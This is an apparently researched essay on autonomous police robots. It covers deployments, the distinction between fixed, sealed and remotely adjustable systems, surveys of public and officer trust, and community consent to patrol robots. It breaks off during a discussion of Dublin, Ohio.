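# Public trust in autonomous police and human override of a disputed machine decision

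## What an autonomous police officer is and what makes it fixed

An autonomous police system is a machine for police work that chooses and carries out at least some of its actions without a human approving each one. It can be a drone, a driverless car or a column on wheels, though people usually call it a robot police officer and picture something with arms and legs. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari define a robot as any mechanical object that senses its surroundings, processes that information and acts on the result. They concede that scholars still disagree about the definition.

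What the machine does matters more than its shape. Isaacs and colleagues divide police work into answering emergencies, enforcing laws, using force and patrolling, and robots already have some part in each. A machine that can coerce people, by force or the threat of it, needs far more public trust than one that gives tourists directions to the metro. It may be wrong about the person in front of it, and people will want to know who can stop it and who is responsible for the harm.

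### From remote control to deciding alone

At one end of the range, a person drives the robot. In June 2026, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County, California, found a wanted man in a dark garage, unresponsive and gripping a large knife. They taped a vehicle-recovery magnet to a drone, and a deputy flew it to within inches of him until the magnet caught the knife and pulled it from his hand. NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) reports that the team established only afterwards that the man was in an altered state of consciousness and had not been setting an ambush. Although the drone disarmed the man, a deputy made every decision. Police in the Polish city of Łódź also control their robot dog remotely. Enikos' *Πολωνία* reports that officers steer it into dangerous places, watch its pictures and speak through it. Some remotely driven robots also help their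 drivers a little, for instance by avoiding a collision or assisting with a grip.

In more autonomous systems, the robot does the task itself while a person watches and can step in. The traffic robots of Hangzhou, in eastern China, work this way. *China's first robot traffic police squad begins operations, highlighting tech-driven management* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, reports that software on the robot picks out a violation in the camera images, such as a rider without a helmet, and the robot speaks a warning. If the rider has not complied after three warnings, the robot records the violation and sends the record to a centre at the traffic police bureau. Popa's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026) explains that a human there decides what happens next, and that the robot issues no penalty and detains nobody. *China puts robocops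 on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, adds that the robots move between preset positions without remote control, while traffic police monitor and dispatch them through a central platform. These are autonomous police systems because nobody approves each warning, but the only thing they do to people on their own is speak to them.

At the highest level of autonomy, the machine decides alone. Isaacs and colleagues use the term "executive control" for cases where an operator gives the robot a broad goal and leaves it to work out the rest, and they note that some robots can already patrol without human supervision. Coercing people without supervision is a much larger step. Dubai's DPR2, a driverless four-wheeled patrol vehicle, leaves that step to officers. Its software looks for wanted faces and number plates, street fights, thefts and people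 carrying blades, according to Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026). When it detects any of these, it alerts the police operations room, and officers take over.

No police force is known to use a machine that decides for itself to coerce someone. A short search of the news up to early December 2026 found none.

The fact that a robot is armed does not show whether a person or the machine decides to use the weapon. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives fixed to a bomb-disposal robot, a type of machine that operators largely drive by remote control. Forces outside the United States have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. A single robot can also be more autonomous in some tasks than in others, so the word "autonomous" in a press release means little unless the reader knows which task it refers to. For example,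 an officer may drive a robot into a building in the morning, and the same robot may patrol at night with nobody watching it.

### What is in service and what forces plan

Most of the recent deployments in the news are Chinese. In June 2025 Chengdu sent a team of four-legged, wheeled and humanoid robots to patrol beside human officers, and in January 2026 a humanoid in police uniform directed traffic from a safety island in Wuhu, as Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026) describes. Hangzhou's squad of 15 robots started work on 1 May 2026. By August their maker, SUPCON, counted nearly 50 such robots in about eight cities and expected close to 200 by the end of the year.

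The Hangzhou squad seems to be more than a demonstration, though its job is narrow. SUPCON told Reuters that its 15 robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings, or roughly a hundred a day each, and had helped reduce the monthly number of helmetless-riding and stop-line violations by more than 40 per cent. Reuters could not verify the figures, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not reply to its questions. A month later, LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) cited police figures that put the number of violations deterred by the robots at over 230,000. These tallies are weak evidence of the robots' effect, because a robot can count its warnings much more easily than the riders who heeded them. The fall in violations would be better evidence if junctions with robots had been compared with junctions without them, but the Reuters story included no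 such comparison.

SUPCON also claims that its robots recognise violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but it is unclear what the figure measures. If 5 per cent of 170,000 warnings were false alarms, about 8,500 people would have received a warning they did not deserve, which is tolerable when the penalty is a polite reminder.

Other appearances look more like display. At the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November 2026 a humanoid called Hangxing No.2 followed preset routes and gave traffic warnings, as reported by Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*. Its maker called the deployment "an exploration" in remarks that Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots join traffic police at China's Hangzhou Marathon* (2026) quotes. The news of a whole robot police station in Bantian, in Shenzhen, is harder still to weigh: NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police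 Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026) leans on social-media posts and viral footage, and runs trials and deployments together. (In the United States, meanwhile, WBUR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) already speaks of a decline.)

Singapore opened a centre for humanoid robots in public safety on 30 September 2026, and the minister Edwin Tong said the first robot should be performing "defined tasks" beside Home Team officers by 2028, according to CNA's *Blast investigations, prison cell searches*. The Home Team is the government's name for its police, civil defence, prison and related services. The model meant for the police would search the scene of an explosion, and an officer can operate it remotely. Nothing in the plan gives a robot power over a member of the public, though searching prison cells for contraband comes closer to that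 than restocking ambulances. Tong said officers will keep the work that calls for judgement, according to The Straits Times' *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*.

Singapore's timetable has already changed. David Sun (2025) reported in *Home Team Humanoid Robots to be Deployed by Mid-2027* that remotely controlled humanoids could arrive as soon as mid-2027 and autonomous deployment would follow from 2029.

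The boldest prediction comes from Ivan Sun, a professor of sociology and criminal justice at the University of Delaware, who spoke at the 2026 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It is only a forecast, and reports of it differ. Elliott's *'Robocops' could patrol Britain's streets within three years, police experts say* has robot officers on full patrol in China within three to five years, and in Britain and other Western countries soon after. GB News' *Robocops who can survive shootings could be fighting crime within two years* quotes Sun as expecting robots to do "straight law enforcement" within a couple of years. The two reports also disagree about the distance from which such a robot could tell that a suspect is armed (100 metres in one, 200 in the other), and neither cites a test. Elliott adds that China's traffic robots already issue fines, but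 Global Times and Popa describe a procedure in which a human decides on enforcement. Sun may be right about the hardware, but the Chinese robots now on the street have no enforcement powers, and according to Popa, Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers and not to equipment, so Sun's timetable requires a change in the law as well as better machines.

### Fixed, self-contained, not remotely adjustable

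Autonomous machines can have three distinct properties that are often discussed as if they were one. A *fixed* system is one whose decision rules or model do not change while it is in service. (The model is the trained software that turns a camera image into a judgement such as "helmet" or "no helmet".) A *self-contained* system decides on board, without needing a live link to an operator or a server. A system is *not remotely adjustable* if changing its rules or model requires physical access to the machine. Adjustment here means changing how the machine will treat future cases, so a machine that nobody can adjust remotely might still have a button that stops it in the middle of a case.

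Each property can occur without the others. For example, a roadside camera might send its pictures to a server, where the police run a model that they froze on the day they installed the camera. The model is fixed, but the camera is useless if the link fails, and a technician could replace the model remotely. A patrol robot that has no radio and learns from each encounter is self-contained, and nobody can adjust it remotely, but it is not fixed, because after a month on the street it will judge people differently than it did at first. The table gives more combinations, all using invented machines.

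| Machine | Fixed? | Self-contained? | Adjustable from afar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside camera, with a frozen model on a server | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robot without a radio that learns on patrol | No | Yes | No |
| Robot that decides on board and gets new software by radio each month | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robot with sealed software that must receive live traffic-signal data before it acts | Yes | No | No |
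| Robot with sealed software that decides on board and never learns | Yes | Yes | No |

A real police robot can be self-contained for one task and not for another. The Hangzhou robots spot violations with onboard computing but time their gestures through a live link to the traffic signals. They are not fixed either, since they had a full functional upgrade within months of their launch. The firm behind the Wuhu robot also wants to keep upgrading its machine, and its general manager told Xinhua that real operational data makes "rapid iteration" possible. Engineers can also split a single judgement between a device and a remote computer. *Eimran Eimon Presents His Research on Split Inference* (Nadar, 2026) describes a technique in which the device sends compact, half-processed data instead of the original video. A police robot built this way would do some of the processing on board but could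 not finish a judgement without the link.

Tong wants Singapore to move from preprogrammed robots to robots that can learn, and in *Launch of AI TechXplore*, Josephine Teo spoke in 2025 of a shift to platforms that "move, think, and act autonomously". Such robots can still be fixed machines, because engineers can train a model on any amount of data and then freeze it before the robot goes out. A robot is fixed if its model does not change while it is on duty.

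The list a robot uses to look for wanted people is a harder case because it goes out of date every day. If the police update the list but not the model, the robot recognises faces as before but stops different people. It seems best to treat the list as part of the decision rules, because it affects whom the robot stops. A strictly fixed robot would then have to work without a list or use an old one, and with an old list it might stop a man whose warrant a court withdrew last week.

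### What a force gains and what it gives up

A police force might want a machine that is fixed, self-contained and closed to remote adjustment, most obviously because a machine that decides on board keeps working when it loses its connection. Radio fails in basements and tunnels, networks go down in emergencies that call for police, and a criminal with a jammer can cut off a robot that depends on its server.

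Security is another reason, because an intruder may find any channel the police use to send new software and could then use a stolen password to alter every robot in the city. Closing the channel removes that route, but someone with tools and enough time alone with a robot may still alter it, an insider may corrupt the software before anyone seals it, and a person who knows what the cameras look for can try to fool them.

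The strongest reason to keep the machine fixed is probably testing. A police force can put one version through thousands of staged encounters, publish the error rates and decide whether they are good enough. Those results apply on the street only while the force uses that same version. If the machine learns on duty or is updated overnight, the force is using a version it has not tested. Even for a fixed machine, the results are only as good as the staged encounters, which will not cover every situation it meets on the street.

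The drawback of a fixed robot is that its mistakes cannot be corrected while it is in service. In Hangzhou, according to the traffic police in LaPresse, the earlier robots worked at fixed angles and could watch only one direction at a junction, which left blind spots. The upgraded ones can turn to follow the traffic. A robot that could not be changed would have kept its blind spots until the police withdrew it. It would also keep any errors of judgement, and every robot running the same version would share them. A force that discovers a fault in its 200 sealed robots must either withdraw them all or leave faulty robots on the street.

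A middle course is to keep one version of the software fixed for some months, test its successor, and then install the new version at the depot. This preserves most of the value of testing, but it does not protect people who encounter a faulty version before it is replaced.

### The man with the phone

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case. A robot is patrolling a shopping street at dusk. Its police force has authorized it to give people orders and to restrain those who do not comply. It is fixed and self-contained, and nobody at the station can adjust it or see through its cameras. A man takes a dark phone out of his jacket. The robot's software classifies the phone as a handgun, and the robot orders him to lie on the ground. He holds it up and says it is a phone. A bystander who saw the screen light up says the same.

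The two of them dispute a fact, whether the object is a gun, and therefore also the order, which had no other basis. A human officer might have made the same mistake in the same light, and might then have looked again or listened to the bystander. The robot may also be able to look again. A fixed model produces the same result from the same image, but the man has moved and the screen now faces the camera, so the new image may produce a different result. The robot can take the bystander's word into account only if its designers gave it a rule for doing so. If they did not, nobody at the station can add one that evening.

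In Hangzhou, a mistaken classification leads to a spoken warning and perhaps a record for a human to read. In Dubai, it leads to an alert in an operations room, where officers decide whether to act. On this street, it has led straight to an order to lie down, and the man must either obey or stay standing without knowing what the machine will do.

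## Acceptance and trust in public surveys

Hardly anyone has encountered a police robot that gives orders, so most of what researchers know about public attitudes to such machines comes from surveys and interviews. Those studies cover at least three attitudes, often mixing them in a single question.

Acceptance means supporting or tolerating police use of a given machine for a given task. Trust means being willing to be vulnerable to another's actions because one expects them to act well. People can trust the machine itself. For example, a woman who walks past a police robot on a shopping street with a dark phone in her hand, without worrying about it, trusts the robot's software. People can also trust the police, who decide where the robot patrols, what it may do there and who sees its recordings.

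People's acceptance of police robots often differs from their trust in them. A shopkeeper who has had two burglaries this year might want a robot outside his door even though he expects it to make mistakes, because nobody has offered him anything better. His neighbour might also want it, but only because she trusts the police and assumes they would not buy a bad machine. A student on the same street might think the robot is more accurate than any officer but oppose it because he expects the police to send it mostly to streets like his. A pollster who asked whether they support police robots would record two people in favour and one against. The pollster would not learn that the student has the highest opinion of the machine, or that a scandal at the police station would probably change the neighbour's mind but not the shopkeeper's.

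Attitudes to law enforcement also differ widely by agency, even when no machine is involved. YouGov's *Law Enforcement*, a poll about American agencies, found a net favourability (the share of people with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one) of plus 45 points for local police departments and minus 5 for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A question about robots "used by law enforcement" doesn't name an agency, so someone who pictures the local police may answer quite differently from someone who pictures ICE.

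Police surveys have rarely measured these attitudes separately, but researchers can do so. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied a military system's autonomy in three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They separately measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians.

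### Support for police AI in Britain

In the largest recent survey, CENTRIC, a research centre on terrorism and organised crime at Sheffield Hallam University, consulted 10,114 people aged from 14 to over 85 across the four nations of the UK. The university's *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025) reports that 61.3 per cent supported the police using AI, 64.0 per cent thought it made the police more capable, and 12.4 per cent thought it undermined them.

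The university's announcement, dated 30 September 2025, does not give the wording of the questions or explain how CENTRIC found its respondents. If people volunteered, those with strong opinions may be overrepresented, and a large sample does not correct for that. The announcement also does not break down the results by race or politics.

Support varied considerably with the task. CENTRIC compared 32 uses of AI and found that acceptance was highest where the risk to the public was low and the technology could prevent serious harm to vulnerable people, for example by identifying people who sexually exploit children. Acceptance was lowest for automating core police functions such as answering 999 calls. A robot that patrols and restrains people would also automate a core function, and would put the public at more risk than a call handler does.

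Respondents worried that the police would blame AI for errors, and 75.5 per cent wanted mandatory accountability processes before the police deploy it. Fewer than 20 per cent believed that enough accountability exists now. Since 61.3 per cent supported police AI, at least 41 per cent of the sample must have supported it without believing that there is enough accountability. These supporters accepted police AI but had rather little trust in it. Of all respondents, 39.6 per cent would not give personal data to train police AI, and only 9.3 per cent were very willing to.

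In the consultation, 54.9 per cent of respondents trusted the police to use AI that supports decisions, but only 36.0 per cent trusted AI to make policing decisions independently. The 19-point gap is probably due in part to people wanting a human in charge. But the first figure measures trust in the police and the second measures trust in AI, so respondents who trust their local officers but distrust software would also contribute to the gap. A better comparison would ask whether people trust the police to use AI that advises officers, and whether they trust the police to use AI that acts without officers' approval.

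### What predicts support in the United States

American research has concentrated on which people support police AI. *Who Trusts the Algorithm?*, a 2026 study, asked 952 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, to rate thirteen police uses of AI. Politics was the strongest and most consistent predictor of support, and conservatives were more supportive of all thirteen uses. How often respondents used AI themselves was the second strongest predictor.

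Members of racial and ethnic minorities were less supportive of facial recognition and of predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for politics and other characteristics, but this does not show that race is irrelevant. If some Black respondents are less conservative partly because of how the police have treated them, comparing them only with white respondents of the same politics removes part of the effect of race. The unadjusted difference still matters to a police chief who wants to use facial recognition in a mostly Black neighbourhood, because the residents' politics will affect whether they support it.

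In *Predictors of public support for AI in policing* (2026), Guler, Kula and Boke analysed the answers of 583 people in three north-eastern states using structural equation modelling, which estimates many relationships between attitudes at once. People who had confidence in law enforcement and supported police funding were more likely to support police AI. So were people who had warmer feelings about AI, were readier to use it or knew more about it. Beliefs about AI, which the researchers measured separately from feelings and knowledge, did not predict support, and neither did media use.

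These results suggest that answers to a question about police AI largely reflect attitudes toward the police. Someone who answers "yes" may be expressing confidence in officers without having an opinion about the software. However, the data come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether confidence in the police produces support for their AI or the other way round. Guler and colleagues also acknowledge that the three states may not represent the country.

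Older research on facial recognition adds a simpler reason for support, the belief that the technology makes people safer. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2019 online survey in which 67 per cent of respondents accepted facial recognition in China, 50 per cent in the United States, 48 per cent in the UK and 38 per cent in Germany. In all four countries, people who thought it improved security were more likely to accept it. In a 2020 American survey in the same review, people who watched more television, particularly crime programmes, were more supportive of police use of facial recognition. This does not quite contradict the later finding that media use made no difference, because watching crime programmes and general media use are different measures.

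Acceptance again seems to be higher than trust. The review also cites a 2024 study in which fewer than a quarter of respondents trusted the government's use of facial recognition. The two surveys had different respondents, so subtracting one figure from the other would not reliably measure the gap.

### What people say about robots

All these surveys concern AI in general or software such as facial recognition. In January 2023, 1,282 adults in Taiwan were asked in a telephone survey whether robots, if they could be police officers, would make people feel safer than human officers do. Of these, 28.7 per cent agreed and 66.5 per cent disagreed.

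Respondents who would feel equally safe with either kind of officer had no reason to agree and could either disagree or give a neutral answer, so the 66.5 per cent may include some people who would accept a robot officer. For comparison, 45.6 per cent agreed that robot civil servants would provide better services than human ones. But that question was about service and the police question was about safety, so the gap may reflect the wording as well as the job. Oddly, people who worried more that technology would let the government control them, or make their skills obsolete, were slightly more favourable to robots overall. Perhaps people who expect technology to be powerful tend both to fear it and to think it would do a job well.

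Interviews give more detail about people's reasons. For *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023), Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in the summer and autumn of 2020. They showed participants photographs of an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential neighbourhood, each edited to include a Knightscope K5, a wheeled American security robot about five feet tall. As far as they knew, none of the participants had encountered a security robot before.

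Participants did not know how much the robot would decide for itself, and this uncertainty was one of their main worries. Those who imagined the robot in control worried about errors, while those who imagined a human in control worried about that human's agenda. The participants therefore separated trust in the machine from trust in whoever runs it, without prompting from a survey designer.

Participants also disagreed about whom to trust with a robot. One woman did not want ICE to have one because she feared that its agents would use it to stop people for the colour of their skin. She did not want her local police in Tacoma, Washington, to have one because a man had died in police custody there. Another participant preferred the government to private companies, saying that a company answers to whoever pays it. Where the robot was used also mattered. One participant could see why a robot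 might protect children at a playground in the daytime, but suspected that at night it would report homeless people sleeping on the benches. Several people took the robot, which is meant to reassure them, as a sign that the area must be dangerous.

Some women said they would feel safer with a robot than with a human guard. One said that a man alone in a dark car park frightened her more than a machine would, because the machine has no bad intentions. Another thought that a robot searching her for weapons would at least not grope her. This is a real argument for robots, and surveys that cover only accuracy or crime will miss it.

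Other evidence on gender suggests the opposite. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) cites a finding that women were less receptive than men to patrolling police robots, and women in the Taiwanese survey were slightly less favourable to robots in general. Marcu and colleagues themselves list earlier studies with conflicting results. Much depends on the alternative that researchers offer, since a woman may well prefer a robot to a male guard but still prefer a well-lit car park with neither.

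A sample of 17 people is too small to show how common any of these views are. It included no Black participants and nobody over 64, and the interviews took place during the protests that followed several police killings, which were on many participants' minds. The study is more useful for choosing survey questions than for predicting how the public would answer them.

Views of robots may also have changed since the earlier research. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (2019) describes studies in which Europeans thought well of robots in manufacturing and security but less well of them in health care and child care. Respondents then may have been thinking of a camera on wheels or a machine that defuses bombs, and could hardly have pictured a humanoid directing traffic.

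### What police officers think

*Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,194 sworn police officers in a provincial capital in northern China in May 2025. Ivan Sun, the sociologist who expects robot officers to be on full patrol within a few years, helped lead the project. Each officer watched two 30-second simulations. In one, a friendly humanoid robot comforted a girl who had lost her parents. In the other, a humanoid robot met a suspicious person in a dark alley and used facial recognition and other investigative tools.

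After each video, the officers rated seven statements from 1 to 6, for a total between 7 and 42. They slightly preferred the crime-fighting robot, which averaged 32.01, to the service robot, which averaged 31.45. The researchers rightly call the difference small, as it amounts to less than a tenth of a point per statement. The description of the survey suggests that every officer saw the service robot first, in which case the order of the videos could account for the difference. More importantly, both robots scored well above the scale's midpoint of 24.5.

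The officers' support is harder to interpret because each score is the sum of seven statements, which hides disagreement between them. The statements cover whether the robot does important work, improves efficiency and keeps the public safe, whether police departments should promote it, whether officers and the public can trust it, and whether it will respect people's rights. An officer who thinks the robot is useful but a danger to citizens' rights might give the first four statements a 6, the two about trust a 3 and the one about rights a 2, for a total of 32. An officer who is mildly positive about everything could reach the same total with mostly 4s and 5s. Most officers who agreed with one statement agreed with the others, so officers like the first are probably uncommon, but they cannot be identified from the published averages.

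Officers were more favourable to both robots if they knew more about AI, had more training in it, felt that their organisation supported it or believed more strongly in their own authority. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, officers under stress were also more favourable, perhaps because they hoped that a robot would take over some of their work. Together, these factors explained less than a fifth of the variation in the officers' scores.

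The officers surveyed may be more enthusiastic than officers in general. The researchers recruited them through police groups on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, with help from a police college. They warn that respondents may have been unusually keen on technology or unusually compliant, in a police system whose leaders prioritise modernisation. Fan, Korivand and colleagues (2024) found less enthusiasm elsewhere. They collected questionnaires from 37 officers and held focus groups with 14 about robots that communicate with the public. The officers were generally sceptical and had little trust in the robots, though most conceded that robots could improve communication.

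These officers' answers don't measure public trust. An officer would work beside the robot and might be glad to send it into a dark alley first, but a person already in the alley has different interests. The Chinese survey included the statement that the public can trust the robot, but the answers show only what officers believe about the public.

### From police AI to a robot officer

The British figure of 61.3 per cent support for police AI does not show that the public would trust a robot officer to make its own decisions. Only 36.0 per cent of respondents to the same consultation trusted AI to make policing decisions independently. At least 25 per cent of the sample, or at least two in five of the supporters, therefore supported police AI but did not trust it to decide alone.

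"AI in policing" also covers many tools that the public will never encounter. A mother may welcome software that helps detectives find images of child abuse but be horrified by a robot that orders her son to lie on the pavement. A detective can discard the software's mistakes before they affect anyone, whereas a mistake by the robot affects her son immediately.

Chen and colleagues similarly go beyond their evidence when they describe the Chinese public as receptive to robotic policing. They cite a 2024 Ipsos poll in which support for AI was 80 per cent in China, against 39 per cent in Australia and 43 per cent in New Zealand. But people can support AI in general without being willing to obey a police robot. The four-country survey of facial recognition is better evidence that acceptance of police technology is relatively high in China, although it concerned cameras rather than robots.

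The inference still has some merit. People who use AI more often are more supportive of police AI, so acceptance of robots could grow as people get used to them. And 36 per cent is a sizeable minority. But using a chatbot at work gives people no experience of being stopped by a machine, and the first people a robot wrongly restrains may become less accepting of it.

People can also oppose most police AI and still accept a robot officer. A woman who would rather meet a machine than a man in a dark car park, for example, might accept a patrol robot but oppose facial recognition. So a police force that wants to know whether people accept a robot officer has to ask about that robot specifically and describe its powers.

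### The safeguards people ask for

When people state their conditions for accepting police AI, they often mention human control. *Citizen Perspectives on Necessary Safeguards to the Use of AI* (Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson, 2023) reports on 111 interviews in eight countries, carried out for a European project on cybercrime and terrorism. The interviewers asked an open question about what the police should do to protect people from the negative effects of AI systems, so participants had to think of the safeguards themselves.

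Participants made 113 recommendations. Many concerned education for officers and citizens, or legal limits enforced by an independent agency. Others covered regular evaluations of the technology, careful vetting of the staff who use it, or collecting less data. Participants repeatedly insisted that humans should make the final decisions, since machines "cannot replicate humans". A small group wanted the police to stop using AI altogether, and a few people saw no harm to guard against.

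A fixed, self-contained robot could satisfy some of these people if its police force regularly evaluated it and published the results, and an independent agency inspected it. But no human can approve its decision before it acts, because it has no communication link. The force could argue that humans made the decision in advance, when they tested the software and authorized the robot to restrain people, but this is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants a human to look at what he is holding before deciding whether to restrain him.

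The interviews cannot show what share of the public would refuse a robot for this reason. They were also about investigating terrorism and online crime, where an officer usually has time to check a result. An officer on the street may have only seconds. That might make some people less insistent on a human decision and others more so.

### Armed robots

A short search found no poll asking the public about armed police robots, although one may well exist. The available evidence is mostly public protest. The Dallas police's use of a robot to kill a gunman in 2016 was the first such killing by police, according to Good Authority, and set off a wide debate about whether it was right. In 2022 Oakland's police dropped a plan to arm robots with shotguns after a public backlash but still intended to fit them with pepper spray, Fortune (2022) reported. That December San Francisco's Board of Supervisors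 barred the police from using robots for deadly force, a week after voting to allow it. The reversal followed widespread criticism, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

A backlash shows how strongly some residents feel, but very little about how many feel that way. The San Francisco case does show that human control is not enough for everyone. Critics objected even though the robots in that proposal were remote-controlled and a person would have made every decision to kill.

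In an American poll by ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, 79 per cent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The poll dealt largely with military AI. When it asked whom people trusted with decisions about AI, the most popular answer, an independent scientific or ethics board, got only 22 per cent. Rocco reports in *New Poll* that 75 per cent of Americans in another survey wanted meaningful human judgement in decisions to use lethal force in war. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, commissioned that survey. The alternative in the question was to leave such decisions entirely to AI, which few people will choose when it is put to them so starkly.

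Answers become less firm when researchers describe a particular situation. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that ordinary polls often find opposition to autonomous weapons, while experiments in the United States suggest that support depends on the context. Many of those experiments used terrorists as targets, which may have raised approval. A comparable question about police would describe a robot stopping a school shooter, which one participant in the security-robot interviews thought was a good use of a robot. He might have answered differently about a robot confronting a man who had only taken a phone out of his jacket.

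If people want a human to decide about killing enemies abroad, it seems right to infer that they also want a human to decide about lethal force against their neighbours. It is less clear that they want this for a robot that only blocks a man's path or holds his arm, because the military polls did not ask about such mild force.

### A machine that nobody can override

None of the surveys above asked about a police machine that nobody can adjust or override, though a thorough search might find one that did. The British question about AI that decides "independently" comes closest, but respondents could easily have imagined an officer watching the machine and able to switch it off.

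*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) describes a study outside policing in which 176 Americans watched videos of robots. Some of the robots could disregard human commands, and the others could only obey. Participants saw the robots that could disregard commands as a greater practical threat, which includes threats to jobs and safety. The result suggests that people would be less comfortable with a police robot that nobody can stop. But a robot that disregards a command seems to have a will of its own, whereas a sealed robot with no radio never receives the command. People may find the sealed robot less sinister, or they may find it worse once it has hold of someone's arm. Participants rated how threatening the robots were, but people accept some things they find threatening, such as armed officers.

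Researchers could easily find out more by describing the robot on the shopping street to four groups of people. All four would read the same account of its powers and its error rate. The first group would also read that an officer can stop the robot by radio and that engineers can change its software remotely. The second would read that only the stop is possible, the third that only the software changes are, and the fourth that neither is. The researchers would then ask everyone whether the police should use the robot, whether they would trust it to judge what they were holding, and whether they would trust their local police to decide where it patrols. If support fell sharply without the stop but hardly at all without the software changes, a police force could keep the sealed model it tested and add a way for an officer to stop the robot.

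## Consent and obedience where robots have patrolled

Surveys can only ask people to imagine a police robot, but people in several American cities have encountered real patrol robots, often in parking garages. These deployments give some evidence of whether communities agreed to the robots and whether people obeyed them. The evidence here comes only from robots that had humans watching them or within call and had no power to restrain anybody.

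A community consents to a police robot when its residents, or a council they elect, choose to have one while knowing roughly what it will do and being free to refuse it. Consent is different from acceptance, which is how people feel about the result. Most residents might like a robot that nobody consulted them about, or dislike one that their elected council openly approved.

Tolerating a police robot is much weaker than consenting to it. A commuter who finds one in the garage where she parks would have to give up an evening at a council meeting to complain, so she will probably just walk past. The police can infer very little from her silence about whether she consents.

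Curiosity is even easier to mistake for approval. In Phoenix New Times' *Uncanny Valley*, an executive of the company that owns Park Central, a Phoenix development, says people "love" its security robot, Parker, and take selfies with it. The selfies mostly show that robots are still unusual. A vote by the tenants to keep Parker after the novelty wore off would be stronger evidence of approval.

### How many robots have lasted

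In August 2026 Proof News, a nonprofit outlet that investigates the social effects of AI, published a count of American security robots. Its reporters contacted contract holders and searched news articles, and found at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. Knightscope, the Californian company that makes the K5, had won and lost the most contracts.

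Thirteen of the 21 deployments counted, or 62 per cent, are no longer running, but this is not a failure rate. Both numbers are minimums, and the count probably misses many robots that never made the news. Daxbot, a robot maker in Oregon, has about 30 to 40 security machines in four states, according to its salesperson in Salem Reporter's *City tests security robots in Salem parking garage*. A robot that patrols a warehouse without incident attracts less attention than the Knightscope robot that fell into a fountain in Washington, D.C., in 2017. Some of the other eight deployments may also have ended, since some property owners did not reply to the reporters. Many of the contracts were pilots, which have an end date from the start. The count also lacks a useful comparison, which is how often cities drop contracts for human guards.

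The count is even weaker evidence about consent, because contracts end for different reasons. San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024, then declined a one-year lease for $21,000 because the robot performed poorly. It had trouble scanning badges and finding its way around, and it did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017) describes a case closer to a community's refusal, in which an animal shelter stopped using its Knightscope robot after a report about it spread widely. But the shelter's neighbours had no vote on the robot and could only make it an embarrassment to the shelter.

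The owner of a shopping mall can keep paying for a robot whatever the shoppers think, so a continuing contract isn't evidence of their consent.

### New York's dog and its subway robot

New York's police leased a robot dog from the robotics company Boston Dynamics. It could climb stairs and carried cameras, lights and a two-way communication system. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who represents part of the city in Congress, called such machines "surveillance ground drones" and objected that the police were testing them on low-income communities of colour. The police ended the lease in 2021 after a public outcry.

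The police later brought the robot back. The protesters had won their fight over one lease without gaining any say over the next. Protest usually has this weakness as a form of refusal, because it works while people are angry, and a police department that waits a year or two may find that they have moved on.

Ocasio-Cortez's objection also raises the harder question of whether a citywide vote counts as consent from the neighbourhoods where a robot patrols. If the whole city had voted for the dog and the police then used it almost entirely in a few poor neighbourhoods, most of the people who voted "yes" would never meet it. It seems wrong to say that those neighbourhoods had consented, but giving each of them a veto would let a small area block a tool that the rest of the city wants there. A reasonable compromise might be to tell voters beforehand where the robot will patrol, so that they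 at least vote on the actual plan.

The city's other robot was a Knightscope K5 that Eric Adams, then the mayor, assigned to the overnight shift at the Times Square subway station. According to Knutsson, who writes about technology for Fox News, the robot could not use stairs and officers had to chaperone it. It therefore saved no police time. The pilot expired in 2024 and the city did not renew it. By then the robot was reportedly sitting unused in an empty shop. City leaders did not answer Proof News' questions about the reason, so there is no fair basis for calling this a public refusal. The robot's need for chaperones and its inability to use stairs are at least as likely an explanation.

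### Dublin, Ohio

Dublin, a city outside Columbus, left a much better record. Its elected council approved the money in advance. The City of Dublin's *City Council Approves 5-Year Capital Improvements Program* lists $450,000 for police patrol robots in a programme of 143 projects costing $325.6 million. The robots were about 0.14 per cent of the total, so a council member could easily have voted for the programme because of its roads and parks without having any view on robots.

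The police also told a committee of residents about the robots. The council appoints the committee to discuss policing with the chief. Many of its first members were people the police had met at protests in 2020, so they were not natural supporters of the police. The City of Dublin's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 May record the chief, Justin Páez, telling the committee that docking stations for the robots "will be installed". Members asked where in the garage the station would go and whether the robots moved. The robots follow a set route at about three miles an hour. No member of the public spoke at the meeting.

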